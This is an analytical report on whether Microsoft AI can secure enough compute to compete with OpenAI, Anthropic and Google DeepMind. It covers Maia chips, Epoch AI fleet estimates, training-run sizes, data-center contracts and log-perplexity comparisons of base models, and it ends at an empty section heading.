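Microsoft could ease the competition for Nvidia chips by moving some work to its own chips. Maia 200, its second-generation AI chip, is designed for inference, which means running finished models. By June 2026 it was working in data centers in Iowa and Arizona, and Microsoft planned to install it in Italy, Australia and South Korea. Nadella said in July that it was supporting models from both OpenAI and MAI.

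Microsoft reports that Maia 200 delivers about 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet, which Suleyman identified to VentureBeat as the GB200. Microsoft AI also adapted MAI-Thinking-1 to Maia 200, compared the chip with the GB200, and reported a 1.4x gain in performance per watt when running its models on Maia 200. The two figures can't meaningfully be multiplied, because one measures performance against money and the other against electricity.

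Maia's gain per watt matters most where Microsoft is short of power. Suppose Microsoft uses 50,000 GB200s for Copilot requests at a site with no spare electricity. Including their share of the other equipment, they need about 104 megawatts. If Maia does 1.4 times as much work per watt, it could handle the same requests with about 75 megawatts. The remaining 30 or so would keep about 14,000 of the GB200s running for MAI, nearly as many as MAI used for MAI-Base-2. If Microsoft could put the Maia racks at another site with 75 megawatts available, MAI could use all 50,000 GB200s.

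However, the chips that serve Copilot may be spread over many regions to be close to users. If so, MAI could run experiments on the freed chips but could not pre-train a frontier model on them. It is encouraging that Maia 200 is in Arizona, where MAI trains, but there is no public evidence that they share a site.

There is no evidence that Maia 200 has trained an MAI model. MAI used Nvidia chips for all the training runs it has described in detail, and both Suleyman and Nadella spoke of running MAI's models on Maia. To move pre-training to Maia, MAI would also have to rewrite much of the software it spent several generations tuning for Nvidia's racks.

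Reinforcement learning is a more plausible use for Maia chips, since most of the computation is inference. They could in principle generate the answers while far fewer Nvidia chips update the model.

Microsoft's big expansion of its Maia chips begins in 2027. The company plans to make them the main hardware for running AI in its own products and to install enough of them to draw several gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). The next version, Maia 300, is also designed mainly for inference. Its network can transfer the stored results of processing a prompt from the chips that processed it to the chips that generate the answer, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

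InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt the headline tokens-per-watt figure in the Maia 300 announcement. Maia 200's figures warrant some caution too, because Microsoft measured them on models it had adapted to the chip. Even if the figures are right, several gigawatts of Maia chips will take time to install. The Nvidia chips they free up would mostly come too late for a training run that starts around the end of 2026, but could help with one in the second half of 2027.

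### Will MAI get the chips it needs?

The best reason to think so is that MAI needs only a small share of Microsoft's capacity. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s would take about 210 megawatts, and Microsoft added a gigawatt between April and June 2026. That gigawatt serves the whole cloud business, not just AI, but Microsoft could still assemble the cluster from a small part of a year's growth. Microsoft also controls the fleet, so Nadella can decide to give MAI 100,000 GPUs, whereas a startup would have to find a supplier and raise the money.

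Self-sufficiency is also the long-term mission Farhadi described to Foley, and the new terms with OpenAI give Microsoft more reason to pursue it. Suleyman has given MAI five years to produce state-of-the-art models. If Microsoft wants to be self-sufficient before its OpenAI license expires in 2032, it can't give MAI last priority for computing capacity for long.

MAI can also argue that it makes up for the chips it uses, because every product that switches to a cheaper MAI model frees chips for other work. Nadella said in July that MAI's speech model had cut GPU costs in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, by 89%, and that its image model had cut them in PowerPoint by up to 84%. However, these savings are a better argument for more small, efficient models than for one giant training run.

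The five-year horizon also weakens MAI's claim on capacity, because it lets Microsoft wait. Suleyman said there was "no immediate urgent need to fill a gap in three months’ time" or six, since Microsoft can already offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a data center is late, those two companies can cite their contracts, while MAI has a roadmap that Microsoft can revise without paying compensation or telling the public.

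MAI can take a few thousand GPUs spread across several sites without upsetting many customers. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands in one place for months, and OpenAI wants the same large sites.

A slump in demand for AI would not necessarily help MAI. Hood said in July that if customers wanted less, Microsoft would slow its purchases of GPUs and processors, which make up most of its capital spending. MAI might then get some idle chips, but it would have to justify an expensive training run to a company that was cutting back.

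MAI will probably get enough capacity for a training run several times the size of MAI-Base-2's. A quarter of the first Wisconsin building would be enough, and at the rate used above, giving it to MAI would lower Azure's growth by less than two percentage points. MAI is much less likely to get a whole Fairwater building in 2027. That would lower Azure's growth by about seven points, and Microsoft would probably have to take at least part of the building from OpenAI.

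## How the scale compares with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI lab) probably each had between 1 and 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in use. MAI's largest disclosed cluster, which it used about nine months later, had about 40,000 H100e. The gap between MAI's largest training run and its rivals' largest runs is probably much smaller, but the evidence on rivals' runs is poor.

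The best public figures for computing power in use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It does not cover MAI, so the table gives only a minimum for MAI.

| Measure | Lab | Figure | Date | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use | OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | End of 2025 | 1.25–2.19 million | Epoch AI |
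| | Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | End of 2025 | 1.01–2.55 million | Epoch AI |
| | Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | End of 2025 | 0.84–1.72 million | Epoch AI |
| | MAI | At least 40,000 H100e | September 2026 | No known upper limit | Chip count from Le Monde Informatique |
| Largest known training run | OpenAI | About 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2026 | 0.8–1.6 × 10²⁶, if Suleyman's ratio is right | Suleyman |
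| | Google DeepMind | | | | |
| | Anthropic | | | | |
| | MAI | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | September 2026 | 2.0–3.9 × 10²⁵ | Calculated from Le Monde Informatique's figures |
| Largest single site | OpenAI | 769,000 H100e (Atlanta, share unknown) | Mid-2026 | 550,000–1.08 million | Epoch AI |
| | Google DeepMind | | | | |
| | Anthropic | 670,000 H100e (Indiana) | Mid-2026 | 480,000–940,000 | Epoch AI |
| | MAI | At least 40,000 H100e (probably Phoenix) | September 2026 | No known upper limit | Chip count from Le Monde Informatique |

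The ranges for the three rivals' computing power are 90% intervals. The ranges for the sites reflect Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, but not any error in identifying the chips.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

OpenAI is the easiest of the three to estimate because it has published the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI explains how it converts those figures into chip counts in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by other equipment. A GB200 needs about 2.09 kilowatts but provides 2.53 times the computing power, which is why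 OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electrical power only tripled.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computers or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only the computers. If it covers the whole building, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 ($16.3 billion) by the likely rental price of chips, and got 1.64 million H100e. This is close to the computers-only estimate, which makes that reading more convincing.

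The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The starting figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a competitor look small. Epoch AI allows for a wide error in either direction. It also estimates that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, which does less work per watt than the rest of the fleet. The central estimate is:

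1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at two Amazon campuses alone. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is reasonable. But it reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which seems low for a company with three-quarters as much computing power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

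For DeepMind, the difficulty is working out how much of Google's enormous fleet the lab gets to use. Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owned and makes two reductions, one for chips not yet running and one for everyone else at Google:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 0.46 estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's machine-learning computing is partly a guess. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of that computing in 2025 served the company's cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind. It attributes the rest of the other half to uses such as choosing advertisements. DeepMind's true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

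OpenAI therefore almost certainly had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but nobody outside Google can say whether OpenAI had more than DeepMind. The new figures agree with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), which put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic at probably more than 1 million. It put Google's total at about 5 million, with only a rough guess at DeepMind's share.

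Comparing the companies by how much computing power they own would be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none.

It is still not entirely clear which chips to count for each company. The OpenAI estimate probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them could raise the estimate by as much as 25%. The Anthropic estimate includes the equivalent chips at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for them. These differences matter when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but they are tiny compared with the gap between either company and MAI.

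### A floor for MAI

The 40,000 H100e in the table covers only the 16,000 GB200s that trained MAI-Base-2. That was one job on one cluster, so MAI's total must be higher. If MAI again kept eight GPUs per rack as spares, the cluster had about 2,000 more GB200s. MAI also had the 4,864 GB300s it used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps the 15,000 H100s that trained MAI-1-preview. Together, these would bring the total to about 73,000 H100e. MAI may also have used other chips for researchers' experiments that it has never mentioned.

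There is no good way to set an upper limit. In May, Epoch AI said it did not know much about Microsoft's internal effort and thought it might be quite large, given the company's size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is firmer, saying that the labs at Google and Meta "presumably use much more compute" than those at Microsoft or Amazon. That is a reasonable inference from the models these labs have released, but it isn't a measurement.

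When Anthropic expanded its contract with Amazon in April 2026, it said it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips". Each is worth about 0.66 of an H100, so Anthropic had at least 660,000 H100e in Trainium2 chips alone, 16 times the minimum for MAI. This comparison doesn't rely on OpenAI's memo or on estimates of power.

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include the chips that run their models for users, while the lower bound for MAI covers only training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. It therefore used about 870,000 H100e for work comparable to MAI's, which is still more than 20 times MAI's lower bound.

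The dates don't match either, which makes MAI look better than it should. The rivals' figures are for the end of 2025, and all three have grown since. Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much computing power it had while MAI was training MAI-Base-2. Its computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of this (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The third-quarter bill was $9.86 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), about three times the first quarter's. If Anthropic's fleet had grown from 1.19 million H100e in proportion to its spending, it would have reached about 3.6 million.

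This is probably too high, because Anthropic seems to pay a high price for some of its new capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, to rent the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. Without that fee, Anthropic's bill grew only about 1.85 times, which implies 2.2 million H100e, and Colossus 1 brings the total to about 2.5 million. The rented part of Colossus 2 would raise this figure, and higher prices elsewhere would lower it. Still, Anthropic probably had around 60 times the floor for MAI by September 2026, about twice the ratio that the table suggests.

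### The largest training runs

The only recent figure for a single training run by any of the three rivals comes from Microsoft. Suleyman told employees that OpenAI used four times as much computation for the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2, which would put OpenAI's run at about 10²⁶ FLOP. Suleyman runs a competing lab, and OpenAI may have trained a larger model.

Independent estimates are of limited help because, according to Epoch AI, there is little data on closed models since early 2025. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs had been growing by a factor of four to five a year. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by outside estimates. If the trend continued from there, a frontier run would take 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, or 20 to 40 times the figure implied by Suleyman.

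The size of OpenAI's fleet makes the trend look too steep. If OpenAI had devoted all the research capacity it had at the end of 2025 (870,000 H100e) to one run, at the 18% of rated speed that MAI's last two base models averaged, reaching 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken about five months and left nothing for other research. OpenAI's chips may run more efficiently than MAI's, and it added many more in 2026, so such a run isn't impossible. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be easy, but that doesn't show that OpenAI stopped there, and the true figure could be several times higher.

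The table has no entry for Anthropic or DeepMind because the only evidence is their chip fleets, which show how much compute they could have used for training but not how much they did use. Both could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP with a small part of their chips.

Meta has disclosed enough for a firmer comparison. It trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that this took around twice as much computation as GPT-4, which would be about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MAI's largest disclosed run in 2026 was therefore probably smaller than one Meta finished two years earlier. FLOP alone doesn't determine which model is better, since methods improved a good deal in between.

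### The largest sites

Anthropic's largest known site is a campus in Indiana, part of a group of data centers called Project Rainier that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. The campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon added around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Anthropic is presumably the only major user. A tenth of this campus would have more computing power than the cluster that trained MAI-Base-2.

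OpenAI's best-known site is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates. It is less powerful than Rainier in Indiana. The largest operating site that OpenAI probably uses is Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, although OpenAI's share of the chips there is unknown. Microsoft has built a site big enough to match its rivals, but its capacity may be taken up by OpenAI, the rival Microsoft most wants to match.

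There is no comparable estimate for the Google campus that DeepMind relies on most. DeepMind's total computing power can't replace that estimate, because it could exceed Anthropic's even if DeepMind's largest site were smaller than Anthropic's.

In 2025 Suleyman reportedly described the 15,000-GPU cluster behind MAI-1-preview as small beside those of his rivals. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s by late 2024, nearly seven times as large. In 2025 Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, which gave it about 18 times the computing power of Microsoft's cluster.

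The gap between the companies' training runs was smaller than the gap between their clusters, however. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run that Meta disclosed in 2025, used only 32,000 H100s. MAI therefore used about half as many chips as Meta on a single known run, though Meta had far more chips for everything else.

### Why the rest of the chips matter

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than for final training runs. At MAI's efficiency, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 71,000 H100e, or 8% of what OpenAI had for research and development at the end of 2025, leaving the rest available for other work.

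MAI has much less spare computing capacity. Training MAI-Base-2 used about three-quarters of the newer chips MAI is known to have, if the GB300s were still in use. That share would be lower if MAI has undisclosed chips, but on the known figures, a run that size leaves only about 5,000 newer GPUs for the rest of the Superintelligence team.

Extra chips help most in training large candidate models, like the ones MAI trained before MAI-Base-1. With 16,000 GPUs, MAI would have to train several such candidates one after another. A lab with 20 times as many could train them all at once and choose the best weeks or months sooner. It could also abandon a bad run without disrupting its whole schedule.

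A lab with enough chips can also run reinforcement learning on its current model while it pre-trains the next. MAI can do this on a modest scale with its GB300s, but it would have to choose between the two if a frontier model needed tens of thousands of chips for both.

Serving users also takes chips. According to Downing's account of the filing, Anthropic put less than a third of its computing spending toward serving users in the first half of 2026 and most of it toward research and development. Revenue from users funds much of that research, since Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter against computing costs of $5.6 billion. If demand drops, Anthropic can also move some of the chips it controls back to research.

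MAI's situation is different because Microsoft's product divisions run Copilot. A successful MAI model would not necessarily leave MAI's researchers with fewer chips. But according to Hood, Microsoft puts Copilot's growth ahead of research, so a very popular model could still delay the next one.

### Growth through 2027

All three rivals will have much more computing power by the end of 2027, but the published figures variously cover operating, contracted and announced capacity. Operating capacity has chips running. Contracted capacity has a customer who has agreed to pay for it, but the site may still be a field with a power connection. Announced capacity may be only a target. The Information reports that many multi-gigawatt sites won't reach full power for years.

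| Lab | Operating at the end of 2025 | Contracted | Forecast or target for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | At least $215 billion with Microsoft, plus other suppliers | "Low double-digit" GW (its own forecast) |
| Anthropic | About 1.4 GW | $900.9 billion in total, mostly for computing, through 2045 | 7–9.5 GW (outside forecasts) |
| Google DeepMind | | | |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed the most because it had to publish its contracts before it sold shares in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes the totals in the amended filing. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, less than 8%, falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Even so, the $70.7 billion is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Some of the money may pay for equipment in advance, so Anthropic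 won't necessarily have 1.8 times as many chips.

Many of the contracts had not yet produced any capacity. Leases worth $321.4 billion had been signed but had not started by June 30, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind each side. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, even if it uses less than those amounts cover. It can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered. The SpaceX agreements from May run until May 2029, but either party can end them with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), so SpaceX could take back those chips for its own models. Later deals raised Anthropic's possible spending with SpaceX to $120.5 billion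 through 2029, according to Forlini.

Forecasts of Anthropic's resulting capacity are fairly close together. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*, cites a projection by the newsletter Measured AI of 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. OpenAI told investors to expect Anthropic to have 7 or 8 gigawatts before the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, indicated in September that Anthropic's demand would be 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Broadcom's figures presumably cover only the chips it supplies, so they are consistent with either forecast of total capacity.

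How much computing these gigawatts can support depends partly on whether they include cooling. A Louisiana site that Anthropic plans to use from the second quarter of 2027 will draw 330 megawatts to supply 245 megawatts of computing. At that ratio, 7 gigawatts would give Anthropic about 4.5 million H100e if its chips were no more efficient than its 2025 fleet. If all 9.5 gigawatts went to computers as efficient as GB200s, Anthropic would have 11.5 million. It is buying newer chips, so its actual total at the end of 2027 could easily be in the upper half of that range.

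Lack of money looks unlikely to hold Anthropic back in 2027, and late construction is a more likely cause of any shortfall. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it sold any shares to the public. Epoch AI concludes that lenders appear willing to finance the buildings and chips if suppliers share the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company plans its commitments around a scenario near the bottom tenth of the outcomes it expects.

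#### OpenAI

OpenAI gives bigger numbers but has published less about its contracts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple as a result. Some outside forecasters estimated in May that OpenAI would have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be 6 to 7 million H100e if all its chips were as efficient as a GB200.

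The "low double-digit" figure for 2027 is OpenAI's internal forecast. If it means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year from the end of 2025, slightly slower growth than in the two years before. That makes the forecast believable, but OpenAI's contracts don't show how much of that capacity will be running by then. Its target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 is even less certain.

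OpenAI's plans also depend partly on Microsoft. If Microsoft falls behind on construction, OpenAI's growth will slow along with MAI's.

#### Google

DeepMind doesn't rent its chips from Google under a public contract, so it has no contracted capacity to report. Google said in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning computing power would go to its cloud business that year, about the same as in 2025. If DeepMind's share of the rest also stays about the same, DeepMind's computing power will grow about as fast as Google's total.

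Google is short of chips too. From October 2026 it is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. These equal about 280,000 H100e, seven times the floor for MAI, and nobody has said whether they are for DeepMind or for Google's customers. Anthropic's contract with Google averages at least $16.5 billion a year, and Anthropic expects "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity to start coming online in 2027. DeepMind therefore has to share Google's chips with a direct competitor, much as MAI has to share Microsoft's, but DeepMind already gets something like half of a very large fleet.

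#### What MAI would need to keep up

Epoch AI expects the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. If that pace continued, MAI would need to go from 40,000 H100e in September 2026 to 160,000 a year later to stay as far behind as it is now. A quarter of the first Wisconsin building would add about 110,000, bringing its total to roughly 150,000, so MAI would almost keep pace.

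A new cluster of 100,000 GB200s would do better, narrowing the gap by taking MAI to about 290,000 H100e, seven times the floor. But the cluster would have only about as much computing power as Anthropic's Louisiana site, one of many Anthropic has lined up. And if MAI already has a lot more chips than it has disclosed, the new cluster would increase its total by a smaller factor.

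## Whether Microsoft can match rivals with less computing power

MAI could compete with far fewer chips than its rivals if it used compute more efficiently, and Suleyman says it already does. On October 15, 2026, he told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. He also said it needed a twelfth of the compute of a similar model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

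The part of the OpenAI claim about quality now has some support. In November, Microsoft published a score for MAI-Base-2 on one of OpenAI's tests that is slightly better than the score for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But OpenAI had by then released two models with much better base models. The "quarter" part is harder to check because OpenAI has published scores without saying how much compute it used to train the models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the scores but says he would still like to see them plotted against training FLOP.

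### What "a quarter" implies

Suleyman's ratio puts OpenAI's run near 10²⁶ FLOP only if all of the following are true:

- The estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for MAI-Base-2 is right.
- Suleyman knows how much compute OpenAI used.
- He counted both runs the same way. A ratio of GPU-hours could differ from a ratio of FLOP, and either total could include mid-training or abandoned runs.
- OpenAI trained the model from scratch. If it started from the base model of GPT-5.5, which came out three months earlier, Suleyman may have left out the earlier training.
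- "A quarter" is not a generous rounding. A third would put OpenAI's run at about 7 × 10²⁵, and a fifth at 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Suleyman is better placed than any outsider to know OpenAI's total, because Microsoft builds data centers for OpenAI and has a license to its confidential methods. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), he told staff that the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, including one code-named Spud that powers GPT-5.6, and that MAI had privately tested its model against them. However, he was also praising his own team's work. Microsoft declined to comment on his remarks, and OpenAI did not respond.

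Even if the ratio is exact, timing may explain some of it. MAI pre-trained its model in August and September 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and training methods improve quickly. MAI's design became 1.69 times as efficient between versions 2 and 4, in well under a year. A lab that trains a few months later should need less compute for the same result, even if it is no better at research.

### A score on OpenAI's own test

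The usual way to compare base models is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss. Testers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

For example, if a model gave the next three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, would be 0.80. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

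On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this as a common measure of progress across the industry and published OpenAI's own scores (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), Suleyman replied on X the same day with scores for MAI's two base models, which he had OpenAI's permission to report. The OpenAI figures below come from *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

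| Base model | Announced or released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 | 41.1% |
| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 0.878 | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | February 2026 | 0.871 | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.848 | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.828 | 43.7% |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 0.819 | 44.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 | 45.7% |
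| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Suleyman told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 was stronger than OpenAI's model, but in November he said publicly that it was "in the same ballpark". The November description fits the numbers better. MAI-Base-2 is ahead by 0.009, or less than half a percentage point of probability, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The lead could easily disappear on different text. The private October tests may have shown a larger lead, but Microsoft has not published them.

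The comparison is possible only because MAI uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on token length. Suppose the negative logarithms for a 1,000-byte piece of code add up to 205. If the tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, the score is 0.82. A tokenizer with longer tokens might produce only 200, and the score would be 1.03, even though the model predicted the whole passage equally well. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects to using the measure across labs partly for this reason. Suleyman suggested that labs with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which converts the total to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes. In the example, the result is about 0.30 with either tokenizer.

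The choice of text could also skew the comparison. OpenAI's test uses its own internal code, held back from training. This could favor MAI, which made code 55% of the pre-training for MAI-Base-1 and may have used a similar mix for MAI-Base-2. It could also favor OpenAI, if OpenAI trained its models on other parts of the same codebase. Outsiders can't measure either effect, and a test on code can't show which model knows more about medicine or law.

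### How far behind 0.819 is

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a better model than GPT-5.6 Sol, six weeks before Suleyman made his first comparison. Astra's base model scored 0.783.

MAI now trails OpenAI by fewer months but by a larger margin in score. In June, MAI-Base-1 roughly matched what OpenAI had released four to six months earlier. In October, MAI-Base-2 matched an OpenAI model from July. Although MAI improved a lot in those months, OpenAI improved more, so the score gap with OpenAI's best released model grew from 0.030 for MAI-Base-1 to 0.058 for MAI-Base-2 by late November. The lag in months is also longer than these dates suggest, since OpenAI's dates are for finished products and MAI-Base-2 was not yet one.

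Even differences this small seem to matter. Pachocki says OpenAI's tests on unsolved mathematics began to produce repeated breakthroughs when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76. No one predicted that threshold, so it is hard to say what a model that scores 0.819 can't do.

Between MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2, MAI lowered its score by 0.059 with 3.8 times the compute and a better design. Another 3.8-fold increase, with a similar design improvement, would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and bring its score to 0.760, level with GPT-6.2 Astra. At MAI's usual efficiency, a quarter of the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin could do that run in under two months. Reaching 0.732, the score of OpenAI's unreleased model, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a little over three months on the same chips.

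This extrapolation rests on two points and is probably optimistic. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so each further reduction tends to take more computing power than the last. OpenAI will also keep improving its models. Still, on these figures, MAI needs one much bigger training run and another round of design improvements, but not a fleet as large as OpenAI's, to train a base model as good as the best one OpenAI had released by November 2026.

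MAI could also catch up if its rivals agreed to wait. Pachocki proposed that labs set a common limit on log-perplexity and promise not to go past it until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would restrict OpenAI long before it restricted Microsoft. But he did not say what the limit should be or who would enforce it, so Microsoft can't base its plans on it.

### Efficiency gain and the claim about DeepSeek

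Microsoft AI measures a better training method by its efficiency gain, which is how much more compute a baseline would need to reach the same loss:

efficiency gain = compute the baseline needs for a given loss ÷ compute the new method needs for that loss

Suppose a baseline reaches a loss of 1.00 with 10²² FLOP, and each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.03. A new method reaches 0.94 with 2 × 10²² FLOP. The baseline would need 4 × 10²² FLOP to reach the same loss, so the efficiency gain is 2. Researchers can estimate the baseline's figure without training a model at exactly that size, by training several smaller ones and fitting a curve to the results.

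Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so on this measure a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the example, a loss 0.01 lower is equivalent to using 26% more compute. Two reasonable test sets can therefore give very different efficiency gains for the same pair of models.

Suleyman told staff that MAI's model needed a twelfth of the computation DeepSeek's did, which is the top of the range Microsoft announced. The company described MAI-Base-2 as 4 to 12 times as efficient in pre-training as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*.

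The twelfth also can't be a comparison of the two actual runs. DeepSeek's model has 49 billion active parameters, according to Ship or Skip's *DeepSeek V4-Pro vs Microsoft MAI Models*. If MAI-Base-2 had used a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute, DeepSeek would have used 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

2.9 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 980 trillion tokens

That is about 20 times as much text as MAI-Base-2's training set, which is not believable.

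A claim by the startup Magic gives a more realistic estimate of DeepSeek's training compute. Magic says it matched DeepSeek's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, or around half of what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so DeepSeek's run comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 49 billion active parameters, that is about 27 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model of this kind. MAI-Base-2 therefore used about three times as much compute as DeepSeek's model, not a twelfth as much.

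Microsoft must instead be comparing scaling curves. It most likely means that a smaller model trained with MAI's methods would match DeepSeek's with a twelfth of the compute, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. At 150 tokens per active parameter, that model would have about 27 billion active parameters and be trained on 4 trillion tokens. Microsoft could also have extended DeepSeek's curve upward and concluded that DeepSeek's methods would need 12 times MAI-Base-2's compute to match it. That calculation would be less reliable because it relies on a model DeepSeek never trained.

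On the first reading, the figure of 12 may favor Microsoft for another reason. DeepSeek trained on about 550 tokens per active parameter, while most of MAI's experiments used 100 to 200. If Microsoft compared DeepSeek's finished model with a curve from those experiments, part of the 12 comes from DeepSeek's choice to make its model smaller, which MAI also does in its own main runs.

This ambiguity affects the "quarter" figure much less. Suleyman described it as a quarter of the compute OpenAI used, and the two models have nearly the same loss. Comparing the actual runs should therefore give roughly the same ratio as comparing points on a curve.

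### Whether the advantage would last

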